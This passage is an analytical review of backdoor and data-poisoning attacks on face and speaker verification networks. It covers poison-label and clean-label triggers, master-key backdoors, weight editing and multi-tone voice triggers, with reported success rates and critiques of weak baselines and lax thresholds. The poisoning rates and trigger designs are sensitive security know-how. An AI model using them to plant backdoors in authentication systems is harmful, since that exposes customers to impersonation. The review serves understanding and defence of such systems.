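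Such a loss addresses both weaknesses of the classifier backdoors. It can keep pulling the triggered face towards the target even after a classifier would have named the target, so θ in the toy example keeps shrinking below 45°. It also penalises the network if it gets worse at recognising everyone else. Dane's thesis reports that the method is highly effective against open-set systems, and Voth and colleagues tested it with physical and digital triggers on two large collections.

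The method requires control of the training procedure, so someone who only supplies pictures cannot use it.

### Poisoned data alone can be enough

Le Roux and colleagues asked whether a data supplier could get the same kind of result. They trained five networks (GhostFaceNet, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet) on a large public dataset of thousands of people. They trained each network for 120 passes through clean data and then 70 through a poisoned version, using the ordinary loss function throughout.

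All five networks were trained with large-margin losses, which are common in face recognition. One such loss is ArcFace, described earlier, which adds a fixed margin to the angle between an embedding and the correct person's centre. CosFace instead subtracts a fixed amount from the cosine of that angle, and SphereFace multiplies the angle.

The margin may also help the backdoor. In the toy example, an ArcFace margin of 30° means the target's centre scores highest only if θ + 30° is smaller than 90° − θ, so θ has to be below 30° instead of 45°. The similarity between two wearers is then at least cos² 30° = 0.75, and their similarity to the target's template is at least 0.87 × 0.85 = 0.74. Both now pass the threshold of 0.7. Real embeddings are less tidy, and Le Roux and colleagues did not train comparison networks without a margin, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

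They poisoned the data in two ways. In the poison-label version, they added the trigger to pictures of random people and labeled them all with one person's name. These pictures have only the trigger in common, so the network learns to map any face with the trigger to one reserved region of the embedding space. They made up 5% of the data. In the clean-label version, they added the trigger only to pictures of the named person, at a rate of 30%. This is presumably 30% of that person's pictures, since one person can't account for 30% of a collection with thousands of people.

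Le Roux and colleagues measured success by taking pairs of different people, putting the trigger on both faces and counting how many pairs matched. One face represents the accomplice's template and the other the attacker's probe. Neither person has to appear in the training data, and the person whose name is on the poisoned pictures doesn't have to take part.

The triggers were a patch of random pixels in one corner that covered under 2% of the picture, a faint sine wave over the whole face, and a mask, which was used only on MobileFaceNet. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASRs) across seven public test collections. It leaves out IRSE50, which had problems with one of the attacks.

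| Trigger | ASR, poison-label | ASR, clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.1% to 7.3% |
| Sine wave | 100% | 6.0% to 83.8% |
| Mask (MobileFaceNet only) | 100% | 100% |

Poison-label attacks reached 100% on IRSE50 too. The clean-label run on IRSE50 with the small patch did not converge, meaning that training did not produce a usable network. When Le Roux and colleagues put this network into a complete system, the system rejected 38.8% of genuine comparisons, against 0.7% with the unpoisoned version. An operator would quickly notice that difference. The only other face network that failed to converge was a GhostFaceNet with a universal backdoor.

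Clean-label poisoning is weaker because the network can get the label right from the named person's face without learning the trigger. In the poison-label pictures, the face doesn't match the label, so only the trigger helps the network predict it. If the 30% does refer to one person's pictures, clean-label poisoning also gave the network far fewer poisoned samples to learn from.

Ordinary performance held up fairly well in the poison-label networks. On the IJB-B test collection at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, ResNet50 wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine comparisons without the patch backdoor and 11.0% with it. With the backdoor, this error rate rose from 15.3% to 20.1% for MobileFaceNet and fell from 30.7% to 26.3% for GhostFaceNet. The unpoisoned networks did not get the 70 extra training passes, so these differences reflect the additional training as well as the poison.

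### How much poison does it take?

If 5% of the pictures in a collection of 10,000 people were under one name, that name would have about 500 times the average number of pictures, and counting the pictures under each name would reveal this.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore repeated the patch attack on MobileFaceNet with less poison:

| Poisoning rate | Lowest and highest ASR over seven test collections |
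|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.1% | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The attack still worked almost perfectly when 0.05% of the training pictures were poisoned, but it failed at 0.01%. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to training in batches of 1,024 pictures. About 60% of batches contain no poisoned pictures at 0.05%, compared with about 90% at 0.01%. They think that at the lower rate, the network loses its response to the trigger between one poisoned picture and the next.

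If that is right, the minimum rate depends on the batch size and other training settings, so 0.05% is not a general limit. Each rate also seems to have been tested with only one trained network. Success was slightly lower at 0.1% than at 0.05%, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

### Do the strangers match because of the poison?

A high match rate between two people with the same trigger does not prove that there is a backdoor, because the trigger may cover so much of both faces that any network would score them as similar. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack that exploits this weakness without poisoning the training data. An accomplice enrols wearing a specially designed pattern, and other people wearing the pattern can then pass as the accomplice.

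Le Roux and colleagues' mask trigger comes from that work. In their complete system, a mask of this type made 97.1% of pairs match on an unpoisoned MobileFaceNet, compared with 97.5% after clean-label poisoning and 97.9% after poison-label poisoning. The 100% in the table above for clean-label poisoning with the mask is therefore very weak evidence that the poisoning worked.

The sine wave has a similar problem, because it can make faces match even on unpoisoned networks. When Le Roux and colleagues tested backdoored spoof detectors together with unpoisoned face networks, a sine wave over both faces made 89.6% of pairs match on MobileFaceNet and 95.5% on RobFaceNet. With clean-label poisoning, the rates were 92.2% and 93.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the first two figures come from pictures of spoofs and the others from pictures of live faces, but it suggests that poisoning had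 little effect. The unpoisoned rate on IRSE50 was only 21.0%, so a benign baseline measured on one network can't be used for another.

The small patch provides much better evidence. The network trained with 0.01% poison failed to learn the backdoor, so its match rate, at most 4.2% of pairs, is an approximate baseline for the same trigger. With more poison the rate rose to nearly 100%, so the poisoning must be responsible for almost all of those matches. Against the same baseline, clean-label poisoning with the patch had almost no effect.

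### Why the two papers disagree

The networks differ in accuracy. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, Voth and colleagues' ArcFace, trained on 100 people, wrongly rejected more than half of genuine comparisons. Le Roux and colleagues' ResNet50, trained on thousands, wrongly rejected about 11%, although on a different test collection. Training on many faces probably also helps the backdoor work on new ones. When thousands of people wear the trigger, the network can't rely on any one wearer's features.

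The thresholds also differ. Voth and colleagues give the FMR for every result, but Le Roux and colleagues do not state the FMR for their ASRs. Their network that failed to learn the patch matched between 0.4% and 4.2% of pairs of different people, which suggests an FMR of roughly 1 in 250 to 1 in 25. At an FMR of 1 in 100, Voth and colleagues' ArcFace backdoor with the hat also succeeded 96% of the time. The two papers' results are therefore much closer for ArcFace, but not for MagFace, where 51.5% of attacks with the hat failed even at 1 in 100. It is unknown how many of Le Roux and colleagues' pairs would still match at 1 in 10,000.

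The attacks have different goals. Voth and colleagues measured whether a face with the trigger matches the target, while Le Roux and colleagues measured whether two faces with the trigger match each other. The second is easier if both faces land in the same reserved region, wherever that region is. The poisoned pictures used by Le Roux and colleagues share a label with one real person's ordinary pictures, so people with the trigger might also match that person's normal template. That attack would be more serious because it needs no accomplice, but they did not report testing it.

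### One impostor and one target, both new

The one-to-one attack is the form that threatens a customer like Ana, and Le Roux and colleagues classify existing one-to-one backdoors as closed-set.

The closest test in an open-set system edited the model directly instead of poisoning its training data. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) changed the last layer of a trained FaceNet so that two chosen people would match each other. They needed some pictures of both people but no further training. The backdoor needs no trigger because it responds to the two faces themselves.

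In the first toy example, Ana's template was (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Ben's embedding was (0, 0.6, 0.8), with a similarity of 0.48. To make such an edit, an attacker can change the last layer so that it removes the direction between them, (0.6, 0.2, −0.8), from every embedding. Ana and Ben then both end up at (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), and their similarity becomes 1. In a network with 512-dimensional embeddings, the edit removes only one dimension from everyone else's embeddings, so other comparisons hardly change.

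By editing a network's weights, Zehavi and colleagues made pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson match 98.47% of the time. In the setting closest to earlier work, the average over pairs was 94.82%, compared with about 37% for a previous weight-editing attack. Accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05 percentage points. So an embedding network can contain a one-to-one backdoor that works on new pictures. But the attacker must be able to change the finished network, and because the backdoor has no trigger, it is always active and lets either person match as the other. The result doesn't show that poisoned pictures could produce the same backdoor.

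As of early December 2026, there is no known published test of a poisoning attack on a one-to-one pair outside the training data. In more recent work, *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a face network that had learned from unlabelled pictures, using subtle triggers such as a change of eyebrow shape or make-up. Their attacker controls the training and combines several losses. One moves triggered faces towards the target, others preserve normal behaviour, and another makes the embeddings of triggered faces unstable under noise, to evade defences that look for unusual stability. They trained classifiers for race, emotion and age on the embeddings and counted how often the trigger produced the chosen answer. This shows that the backdoor survives in the embeddings, but not that an impostor would pass a verification threshold for a particular person.

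Such an attack is difficult because the poisoned data has to contain information about where Ana's template will be. If the attacker includes pictures of her, she is in the training data, though a test could still use new pictures of her for the template. Without pictures of her, the network has no information that separates her from any other future customer, so the impostor would have to match enrolled people in general. Le Roux and colleagues' attempts at such universal attacks never exceeded an ASR of 15.2%.

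## Can one poisoned model let an attacker pass as any enrolled user?

It can if the network takes two faces and decides directly whether they match. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) built a backdoor into such a network that let each of three attackers pass as most of the people they tried to impersonate. Le Roux and colleagues failed to do the same with networks that produce embeddings, which are then compared by cosine similarity. The geometry of embeddings explains much of the difference.

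### One face that matches everybody

Guo, Tondi and Barni attacked a Siamese network, which passes two face pictures through the same feature extractor. Its decision layers then combine the two results and output "match" or "no match". The developer trains the network on pairs of pictures labelled "match" or "no match". To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces one face with their own in a share of the training pairs and labels those pairs "match", regardless of who the other person is.

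The trigger is the attacker's own face, so the attacker needs no accessory that a guard might notice. Because the other face varies across the poisoned pairs, only the attacker's face reliably predicts the label. If an attacker with ten photos poisons 1% of 100,000 pairs, each photo appears in about 100 poisoned pairs, mostly with different people.

The attacker has to control the training, because someone who only supplies pictures labelled by name doesn't decide which pictures are paired or how each pair is labelled. Guo, Tondi and Barni kept the feature extractor fixed and trained only the decision layers, so the whole backdoor is in those layers.

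The researchers trained the network on VGGFace2, a large public collection, and tested it on two others, LFW and YouTube Faces (YTF). Before training, they removed 564 people from VGGFace2 who also appear in the test collections. The three authors acted as the attackers, each using ten photos for the poisoning and three new ones for the test. The network had not been trained on the people being impersonated, and no attack photo was a copy of a training photo. This is a much fairer test than many in the early literature, though three attackers with three photos each cover little of the variation in faces, cameras and lighting.

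### How often it worked

With 1% of the training pairs poisoned, a single photo of an attacker matched between 56% and 79% of the people in LFW, depending on the attacker. At 3%, the range was 85% to 98%. The same photos matched only 0.55% to 1.78% of people on an unpoisoned network, so the poisoning clearly caused the matches.

Guo, Tondi and Barni also counted how often at least one of an attacker's three photos matched. By this measure, the attack succeeded about 84% to 86% of the time on LFW at 1% poisoning. If the three attempts were independent, even the weakest attacker, at 56% per photo, would have reached

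1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 91%

All three attackers fell short of that, so some enrolled people must have been harder to match than others, whichever photo the attacker used. On the unpoisoned network, three attempts could have succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, three times the highest single-photo rate.

The network was weak by current standards. Its accuracy on LFW was about 94%, while the five unpoisoned networks in Le Roux and colleagues' study reached 98.9% to 99.8%. The benign baseline also suggests a lax acceptance threshold, because it corresponds to accepting between 1 in 180 and 1 in 56 zero-effort impostors, while NIST's login rules allow 1 in 10,000. The paper's success rates don't show how many attacks would succeed at that level.

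### Where the figure of 90% comes from

The same three researchers, Guo and colleagues, report in their survey that the attack has a success rate above 90% at 1% poisoning and an accuracy of 94% on clean data. The original results don't support that combination. At 1% poisoning, the only success rate above 90% was 90.26%, which one attacker reached on YTF with three photos. The network's accuracy on YTF was about 86%. The 94% accuracy comes from LFW, where no attacker exceeded 90% at this poisoning rate, even with three photos.

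On LFW, where the network was fairly accurate, a single photo worked 56% to 79% of the time. A reader who knows only the survey would expect it to work nine times out of ten on such a network.

### The attempts on embedding networks

Le Roux and colleagues tried two ways of planting a universal backdoor in the five networks from their all-to-one experiments, using the same triggers. In the first, they added the trigger to pictures of random people and shuffled the names on those pictures, so that training would pull triggered faces towards many people at once. In the second, they left the names correct and added a term to the loss:

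loss = L_face + λ · (average distance between ordinary and triggered embeddings)

L_face is the usual face recognition loss, and λ sets the weight of the added term. They call this version clean-label, but the attacker must control the training procedure as well as the data.

The table gives the highest success rate for each network over all triggers and all seven test collections. The last column shows how often two different people matched when both had the trigger.

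| Network | Shuffled names, highest ASR | Added loss term, highest ASR | Shuffled names, both people with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNet | 15.2% | 9.4% | 99.9% to 100% |
| RobFaceNet | 6.3% | 4.8% | 100% |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.1% | 4.7% | 95.5% to 100% |
| ResNet50 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 100% |
| IRSE50 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 100% |

The shuffled names produced an all-to-one backdoor rather than a universal one. Triggered faces gathered in one region of the embedding space, and on three of the networks that region contained hardly any enrolled users. On MobileFaceNet, a triggered face matched an ordinary one in at most 0.1% of pairs. When MobileFaceNet failed to learn the all-to-one patch backdoor, it matched 0.4% to 4.2% of pairs of different people. So the universal poisoning seems to have made the attacker less likely than an ordinary stranger to pass as a random enrolled user.

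Even the 15.2% overstates the attack's success. It comes from CFP-FP, a collection that includes faces in profile, and the same network's rates on the other six collections were between 0.9% and 11.5%. Some of these matches would have occurred without a universal backdoor, since a GhostFaceNet with the largely ineffective clean-label patch backdoor matched 5.0% of pairs on CFP-FP.

Le Roux and colleagues' detailed results only partly support their observation that the highest attack rates came from the models that converged worst. The GhostFaceNet with the patch trigger did fail to converge. It rejected 99.1% of genuine comparisons at an FMR of 1 in 1,000, and its attack rate peaked at 10.6%. But the network that reached a 15.2% attack rate used the sine-wave trigger, and it rejected 13.8% of genuine comparisons, slightly fewer than the unpoisoned version's 16.7%. A safer reading is that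 GhostFaceNet separates people least well and so leaves the most room for a universal match, since it had the highest error rates of the five even without poison.

### Why one embedding can't be close to everyone

Suppose three customers have the templates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The best embedding for an attacker who wants to match all three is (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Its cosine similarity to each template is 0.58, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 rejects the attacker for all three customers. An attacker who targets only the first two can use (0.71, 0.71, 0) and pass as either one.

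More customers and more dimensions don't help. Let u be the attacker's embedding and e₁, …, eₙ the templates of n customers, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. By a generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared similarities can't add up to more than 1:

(u · e₁)² + … + (u · eₙ)² ≤ 1

If the attacker's similarity to each of n people has to be at least the threshold t, then nt² ≤ 1, so n can't exceed 1/t². With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker can match at most two people, however many customers the bank has.

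Real templates are not exactly at right angles. Let s be the average similarity between different people in the group that the attacker wants to match. Adding up their templates gives an arrow whose squared length is n + n(n − 1)s. The attacker's similarities to the n templates add up to at least nt, and this sum can't exceed the arrow's length. Squaring both and dividing by n gives

nt² ≤ 1 + (n − 1)s

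An attacker can match everyone in a large group only if s, the average similarity between strangers, is at least about t², where t is the match threshold. For a threshold of 0.7, s must be at least about 0.49.

Practical thresholds are often lower, which loosens the limit. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives a distance of 1.18 as the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 1,000 on the networks it studied. That equals a cosine similarity of 1 − 1.18²/2 = 0.30. The attacker could then match up to ten people whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. To match everybody, the average similarity between strangers would have to be about 0.09. That is well below the threshold, so a network could tell its customers apart and still allow one face to match them all. An operator can check for this by measuring the average similarity between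 strangers.

Large-margin training works against such crowding by pushing different people's embeddings apart, and a 512-dimensional space has plenty of room. *ArcFace* (2018), which introduced the loss of that name, gives a formula for the expected angle between nearest neighbours when people are spread evenly. By that formula, going from 10,000 people to 100 million shrinks the angle by only about 3.5%.

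Terhörst and colleagues generalized the argument by requiring only that no two enrolled people match each other. They computed how many people fit into the space and how many of them a single face can match. With a distance threshold of 0.4, the best possible face matches 12.5% of the people on a circle and 7.5% of those on an ordinary sphere. They solved the problem for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated from there. They concluded that such a face could match a substantial share of enrolled people only in spaces with fewer than about ten dimensions, but they warn that the extrapolation gives only a rough idea of the magnitude.

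### Real networks are more crowded than the theory assumes

If face embeddings were spread evenly over a 512-dimensional sphere, two strangers would reach a similarity of 0.30 roughly once in a trillion comparisons. On the networks Terhörst and colleagues studied, this happens once in a thousand. Different people's embeddings evidently cluster in some parts of the space, and an attacker can look for those parts without poisoning anything.

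Terhörst and colleagues examined faces that other researchers had generated for this purpose. One set had matched 17% to 22% of identities at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 on the older networks it was optimised for. On six newer networks, the generated faces matched only 0.01% to 0.31% at the same setting, about as many as an ordinary stranger's face would, so they don't transfer to the newer networks. Those networks may still have crowded regions, but nobody in the study optimised faces against them to find out.

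Attacks that do adapt to the network have done better. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) covered 58.5% of the 5,749 people in LFW with nine generated faces, and more than 90% with 80. The nine faces covered an average of 6.5% each, so the attack needs many faces for wide coverage. In *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021), Amada, Liew and colleagues imperceptibly changed the pixels of a face picture so that it matched 99% of the tested identities on one network, including people they had not used to compute the change.

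That result is consistent with the inequality. If the network compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a single embedding can match 99% of a large group only if the average similarity within the group is at least about t². This limit therefore protects a system only to the extent that its network keeps different people's embeddings apart. An attacker who controls training could try to crowd everyone's embeddings together instead of moving only the triggered ones. The loss term that Le Roux and colleagues added rewards this to some extent, because it moves the triggered embeddings and everyone else's toward each other. But the ordinary face loss kept people's embeddings apart, and the attack failed.

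### Why a network that judges pairs escapes the limit

Cosine similarity is a fixed formula, so if an attacker's embedding is far from an enrolled user's template, training can raise the low score only by moving one of the two. When a system uses a trained decision layer instead, training can also change the rule for comparing two faces.

In the first toy example, the system rejected Ben because his similarity to Ana's template was 0.48. Suppose the decision layers instead compute the probe's similarity to the template and its similarity to Ben's face, and use the larger one as the score. When Ben claims to be Ana, the second similarity is 1, so the system accepts him. It would also accept him as any other customer, because the second similarity doesn't depend on the template. When Ana claims to be herself, her probe has a similarity of 0.96 to her template and 0.36 to Ben's face, so her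 score is still 0.96.

This rule doesn't move anyone's embedding, and it works however far apart the customers' embeddings are. Guo, Tondi and Barni kept the feature extractor fixed, so their network's decision layers must have learned this rule or one with a similar effect. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) and *MASTERKEY* (2023) also report universal backdoors for voices.

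Who is at risk also depends on where the backdoor is in the network. As with Chen and colleagues' VGG-Face, a bank that took over only the feature extractor would not get the backdoor, but one that bought the complete network, including the decision layers, would expose every customer to the attacker.

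## Do these attacks work on voice and behaviour as well as faces?

Researchers have poisoned voice verification networks so that attackers pass as enrolled speakers, with reported success rates of up to 100%. Most of these tests used thresholds that would probably also accept many ordinary strangers, so the rates are a poor guide to the risk for a bank's telephone line. There is only weak evidence that a trigger helps the attacker when verification uses touchscreen gestures.

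### What is different about speech

A voice system also compares embeddings, but its recordings vary in length. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, cut each recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds and described each frame by its energy in 40 frequency bands. The network turns the frames into one embedding, and the system averages the embeddings of several recordings to make the template. Developers often train on short segments cut from longer recordings. A data supplier doesn't control where the cuts fall, so a trigger at one fixed position could end up outside the segment.

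Many sounds can serve as triggers. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) list ultrasonic tones, birdsong, footsteps, the echo of a particular room and an emotional tone of voice. Their own attack, on transcription, uses a person's natural voice. A trigger can even replace the voice. Zhai and colleagues' networks computed embeddings for tones without any speech, whereas a face detector would reject a card with a pattern on it. A commercial system might discard such tones before they reach the network, or ask for a particular phrase.

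The sound also has to reach the system. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that deliver audio digitally from those that play it into a microphone, where echo, noise and the equipment distort it. A traditional telephone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which rules out ultrasonic triggers.

### Why one trigger for everybody fails

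Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the training data but doesn't control the training and knows nothing about future customers. The simplest plan, adapted from an early image attack called BadNets, is to put the same trigger in the data labelled with each training speaker's name and hope that the network associates it with everyone.

This plan conflicts with the training loss, which pushes different speakers' embeddings apart even though they all share the same trigger. The network can either ignore the trigger, so the attack fails, or move every speaker's embedding towards the trigger, so it can no longer tell speakers apart.

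Zhai and colleagues instead used many triggers:

1. Compute an average embedding for each training speaker with a clean network.
2. Sort the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices.
3. Add a quiet tone to the training data of each cluster, at a different frequency for each, with a poisoning rate of 15%.
4. Claim to be the target and play all 20 tones in turn.

A new customer's voice will often resemble the voices in one of the clusters, so that cluster's tone may be close enough to the customer's template to be accepted. The attack was tested on two older types of voice network, d-vector and x-vector, using TIMIT, which contains clean recordings of people reading sentences, and VoxCeleb, which contains speech from YouTube videos.

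| Network and data | EER, unpoisoned | EER, one trigger | ASR, one trigger | EER, 20 triggers | ASR, 20 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

The single trigger succeeded only once, on a network whose equal error rate (EER) had risen to 21.1%. With 20 triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 45% in all four cases, and the EER rose by about one percentage point or less in three of them. The same tones matched at most 4% of the time on unpoisoned networks, so the poisoning caused the matches. However, the tones are easy to detect. *STEP* (2026), a detection method, recognised them with an EER of 1.2%.

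### Twenty tries counted as one

Zhai and colleagues measured the ASR by enrolling one speaker at a time, playing the whole series of tones and counting a success if any tone passed. The 63.5% is therefore the share of enrolments for which at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. Zhai and colleagues expect a higher rate when a system has many enrolled speakers, since a tone could then match any of them. That applies only if the system searches all its templates, so it wouldn't help an attacker against a bank that checks only the claimed customer's template. NIST's limits on failed attempts would also slow down a series of 20.

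Ordinary strangers might do just as well with 20 attempts. Zhai and colleagues chose the threshold that minimises the sum of the false match rate (FMR) and the false non-match rate, which is usually close to the EER point. Suppose the FMR there equals the EER of 5.3% for the poisoned d-vector network on TIMIT. If 20 strangers each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets in is

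1 − (1 − 0.053)²⁰ = 66%

The attack reached 63.5%. For the other three rows of the table, the same calculation gives 94%, 56% and 97%, compared with attack rates of 52.0%, 47.3% and 45.0%. The calculated figures are probably too high because real attempts are not fully independent. Still, at such a lax threshold, the backdoor may give an attacker little advantage over having a group of friends attempt verification. It could help much more at a strict threshold, where strangers almost never match, but Zhai and colleagues did not test one.

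### One spoken trigger for unknown targets

*MASTERKEY* replaces the series of tones with a single trigger of about three seconds that sounds like speech. The researchers used their own network to compute embeddings for many speakers with public recordings, then averaged them, because the average is as close as possible to everyone at once. A speech generator then produced a sentence in a voice with that average embedding. They added the sentence to every training speaker's audio at a poisoning rate of 15% and fine-tuned six pretrained networks on the poisoned data.

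In all, they poisoned 53 models in various ways and tried to impersonate the same 310 speakers on each. None of the 310 had been in the training data. These are the main results with one of the two losses they tested:

| Network | ASR, unpoisoned | ASR, poisoned | EER, unpoisoned | EER, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Vgg-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
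| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.8% | 6.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an ASR of 100% at 15% poisoning and around 50% at 3%, but these figures must come from different networks. On D-Vector, the ASR was 100% at 15% poisoning and 0% below 9%. It also fell to 0% when fewer than three quarters of the training speakers had poisoned audio, which would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who supplies only part of the training data. The attack was less sensitive to the poisoning rate on Vgg-M, where the ASR ranged from 43% to 87.5%. But the trigger already matched 52.2% of targets on the unpoisoned Vgg-M, so at some rates the poisoning seems to have made the attack slightly less effective.

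The comparison with the cluster attack also needs care, because the two papers attribute the same results to different datasets. *MASTERKEY* lists an EER of 13.0% and an ASR of 52.0% for that attack on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, but Zhai and colleagues reported those figures for VoxCeleb.

### What a threshold of 0.75 means

*MASTERKEY* uses the same threshold for every network, counting an attack as successful when the cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, and does not report the FMR at this threshold. The same threshold can correspond to very different FMRs, depending on how close together a network places different speakers.

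A similarity threshold of 0.75 may have been quite strict before poisoning. On one clean network, the researchers compared outside speakers with about 900 public speakers, and the closest public speaker had an average similarity of just over 0.7. That suggests roughly one stranger in a thousand reached 0.7, and fewer reached 0.75.

After poisoning, the threshold can be very lax. In another experiment, the researchers enrolled 921 speakers, poisoned the network with data from 500 others, and found that the trigger matched all 921, with an average similarity of 0.92. By the same geometry that limits universal face attacks, the average similarity s between different speakers' templates then has to be at least about the square of the trigger's average similarity to them:

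s ≥ 0.92² = 0.846

Two average strangers are therefore more similar than the threshold requires. Let f be the share of pairs above 0.75. These pairs have a similarity of at most 1, and the others have at most 0.75, so

f + 0.75(1 − f) ≥ 0.846, which gives f ≥ 38%

More than a third of the pairs of different speakers would match each other at this threshold. The FMR may be lower for fresh recordings because they vary more than averaged templates, but it is unlikely to be near the 1 in 10,000 that NIST's login rules require. An operator would have to raise the threshold to keep customers out of each other's accounts, and it is unknown how many of the 921 attacks would still succeed at the higher threshold.

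*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* instead uses the attacker's own voice as the trigger and requires the attacker to control training. The network compares embeddings by cosine similarity, so the same geometric limit applies. The highest ASRs were 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb, but the attacker had ten attempts per target and used the same ten recordings as in training. When the researchers drew the attacker's recordings at random, the rates fell to 91.0% and 74.8%.

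### Attacking through a similar speaker

An attacker targeting a particular customer can look for a similar voice in the training data. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* tests this with ECAPA-TDNN, a more modern voice network, on VoxCeleb2, a dataset of 5,994 speakers. The triggers are clicks from pens, keyboards and computer mice. Each lasts 220 milliseconds, is about as loud as the speech and can occur anywhere in a recording.

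The researchers first built an identification backdoor that linked each of many clicks to a speaker. For each click, they chose a group of training speakers, usually 250, and picked one of them as the speaker to impersonate. They added the click to 20% of the other members' recordings and relabelled those recordings with the chosen speaker's name.

| Links in one model | Share of recordings poisoned | Average ASR | Accuracy without a click |
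|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 8.2% | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| 20 | 16.6% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 16.6% | 66.0% | 91.1% |

An unpoisoned network had an accuracy of 92.2%, so even 50 backdoors hardly affected ordinary use. In the model with 50 backdoors, success ranged from 50% to 93% depending on the click. A click led to the speaker assigned to a different click in at most 0.35% of tests. When all 20 speakers shared one click, the average ASR dropped to 5.1%, about the 5% expected if the network picked a speaker at random.

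For verification, the researchers wanted to impersonate people from another collection, VoxCeleb1, who were not in the training data. For each target, they used a clean network to find a training speaker with a similar voice to act as a stand-in. The click makes anyone sound like the stand-in to the network, and the attack works if the stand-in's voice is similar enough to the target's.

In a simplified model, the two similarities multiply. If speech with the click has a similarity of 0.9 to the stand-in, and the stand-in has a similarity of 0.6 to the target, the attacker's speech has a similarity of about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the target. If the stand-in's similarity to the target is 0.9 instead, the result is 0.81.

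The attack generally succeeded more often when the paired speakers were more similar. The researchers first reused the identification model with 20 links and paired each of its chosen speakers with the most similar person in VoxCeleb1. The similarities ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and the ASR was mostly below 20%. They then trained a new model on the 20 most similar pairs in the two collections, with similarities from 0.75 to 0.98. Several pairs above 0.80 had an ASR over 90%, though some attacks failed even at high similarity. The EER rose from 2.38% to 2.61% in the first model and to 2.55% in the second.

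Such close stand-ins are rare. The 20 best pairs involve only 1.7% of the 1,211 people in VoxCeleb1, and most of the others had a similarity of between 0.50 and 0.70 to their closest training speaker. This may also be why the cluster attack, which relies on the same kind of resemblance, did not work when the researchers tried it on VoxCeleb2. Zhai and colleagues had used only 500 VoxCeleb speakers and older networks.

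The study also does not report how often the system accepts the stand-in as the target without any click, so its high success rates lack an important baseline. The system might do so if two people have a similarity of 0.98, especially since the study sets the threshold at the EER point, where roughly one stranger in 40 would pass. The attacker needs recordings of the target to find a stand-in, and could instead use them to try cloning the target's voice. Kamel and colleagues consider cloning easy to scale, and it needs no access to the training data.

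### High scores that are only for identification

Some recent voice studies still test only closed-set identification. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a filter that slightly delays some frequencies relative to others. The filter barely changes the speech, according to automatic quality measures. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack success rate was 94.7% to 99.7% across three networks and two datasets.

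These networks only identified speakers from among the 251 they were trained on, so the scores do not measure how often an attacker would pass verification as a customer. In the multi-target study, the same poisoned model had an average ASR of 75.4% for identification but mostly less than 20% for verification, although the verification test also involved different people.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments are more useful on playback. They played 200 triggered recordings for each network through a smartphone and recorded them with a computer one metre away. After playback, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN, rose from 98.5% to 99.0% on an x-vector network, and fell from 96.0% to 78.0% on RawNet3, which works on the raw sound wave. Strong background noise reduced ECAPA-TDNN's ordinary accuracy from 98.9% to 45.8%, but the attack success rate was still 98.2%, so an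 attacker may have less trouble than a genuine user in a noisy room.

When Xiong and colleagues removed frequencies above 3.4 kHz, roughly as a telephone line does, ordinary accuracy on ECAPA-TDNN fell to 13.6% but the ASR was still 98.9%. The trigger's filter delays frequencies mainly around 4 kHz, so much of the trigger should have been gone. The network may have been classifying any speech without high frequencies as the target. Testing the same recordings without the trigger would settle this, but they do not report such a test.

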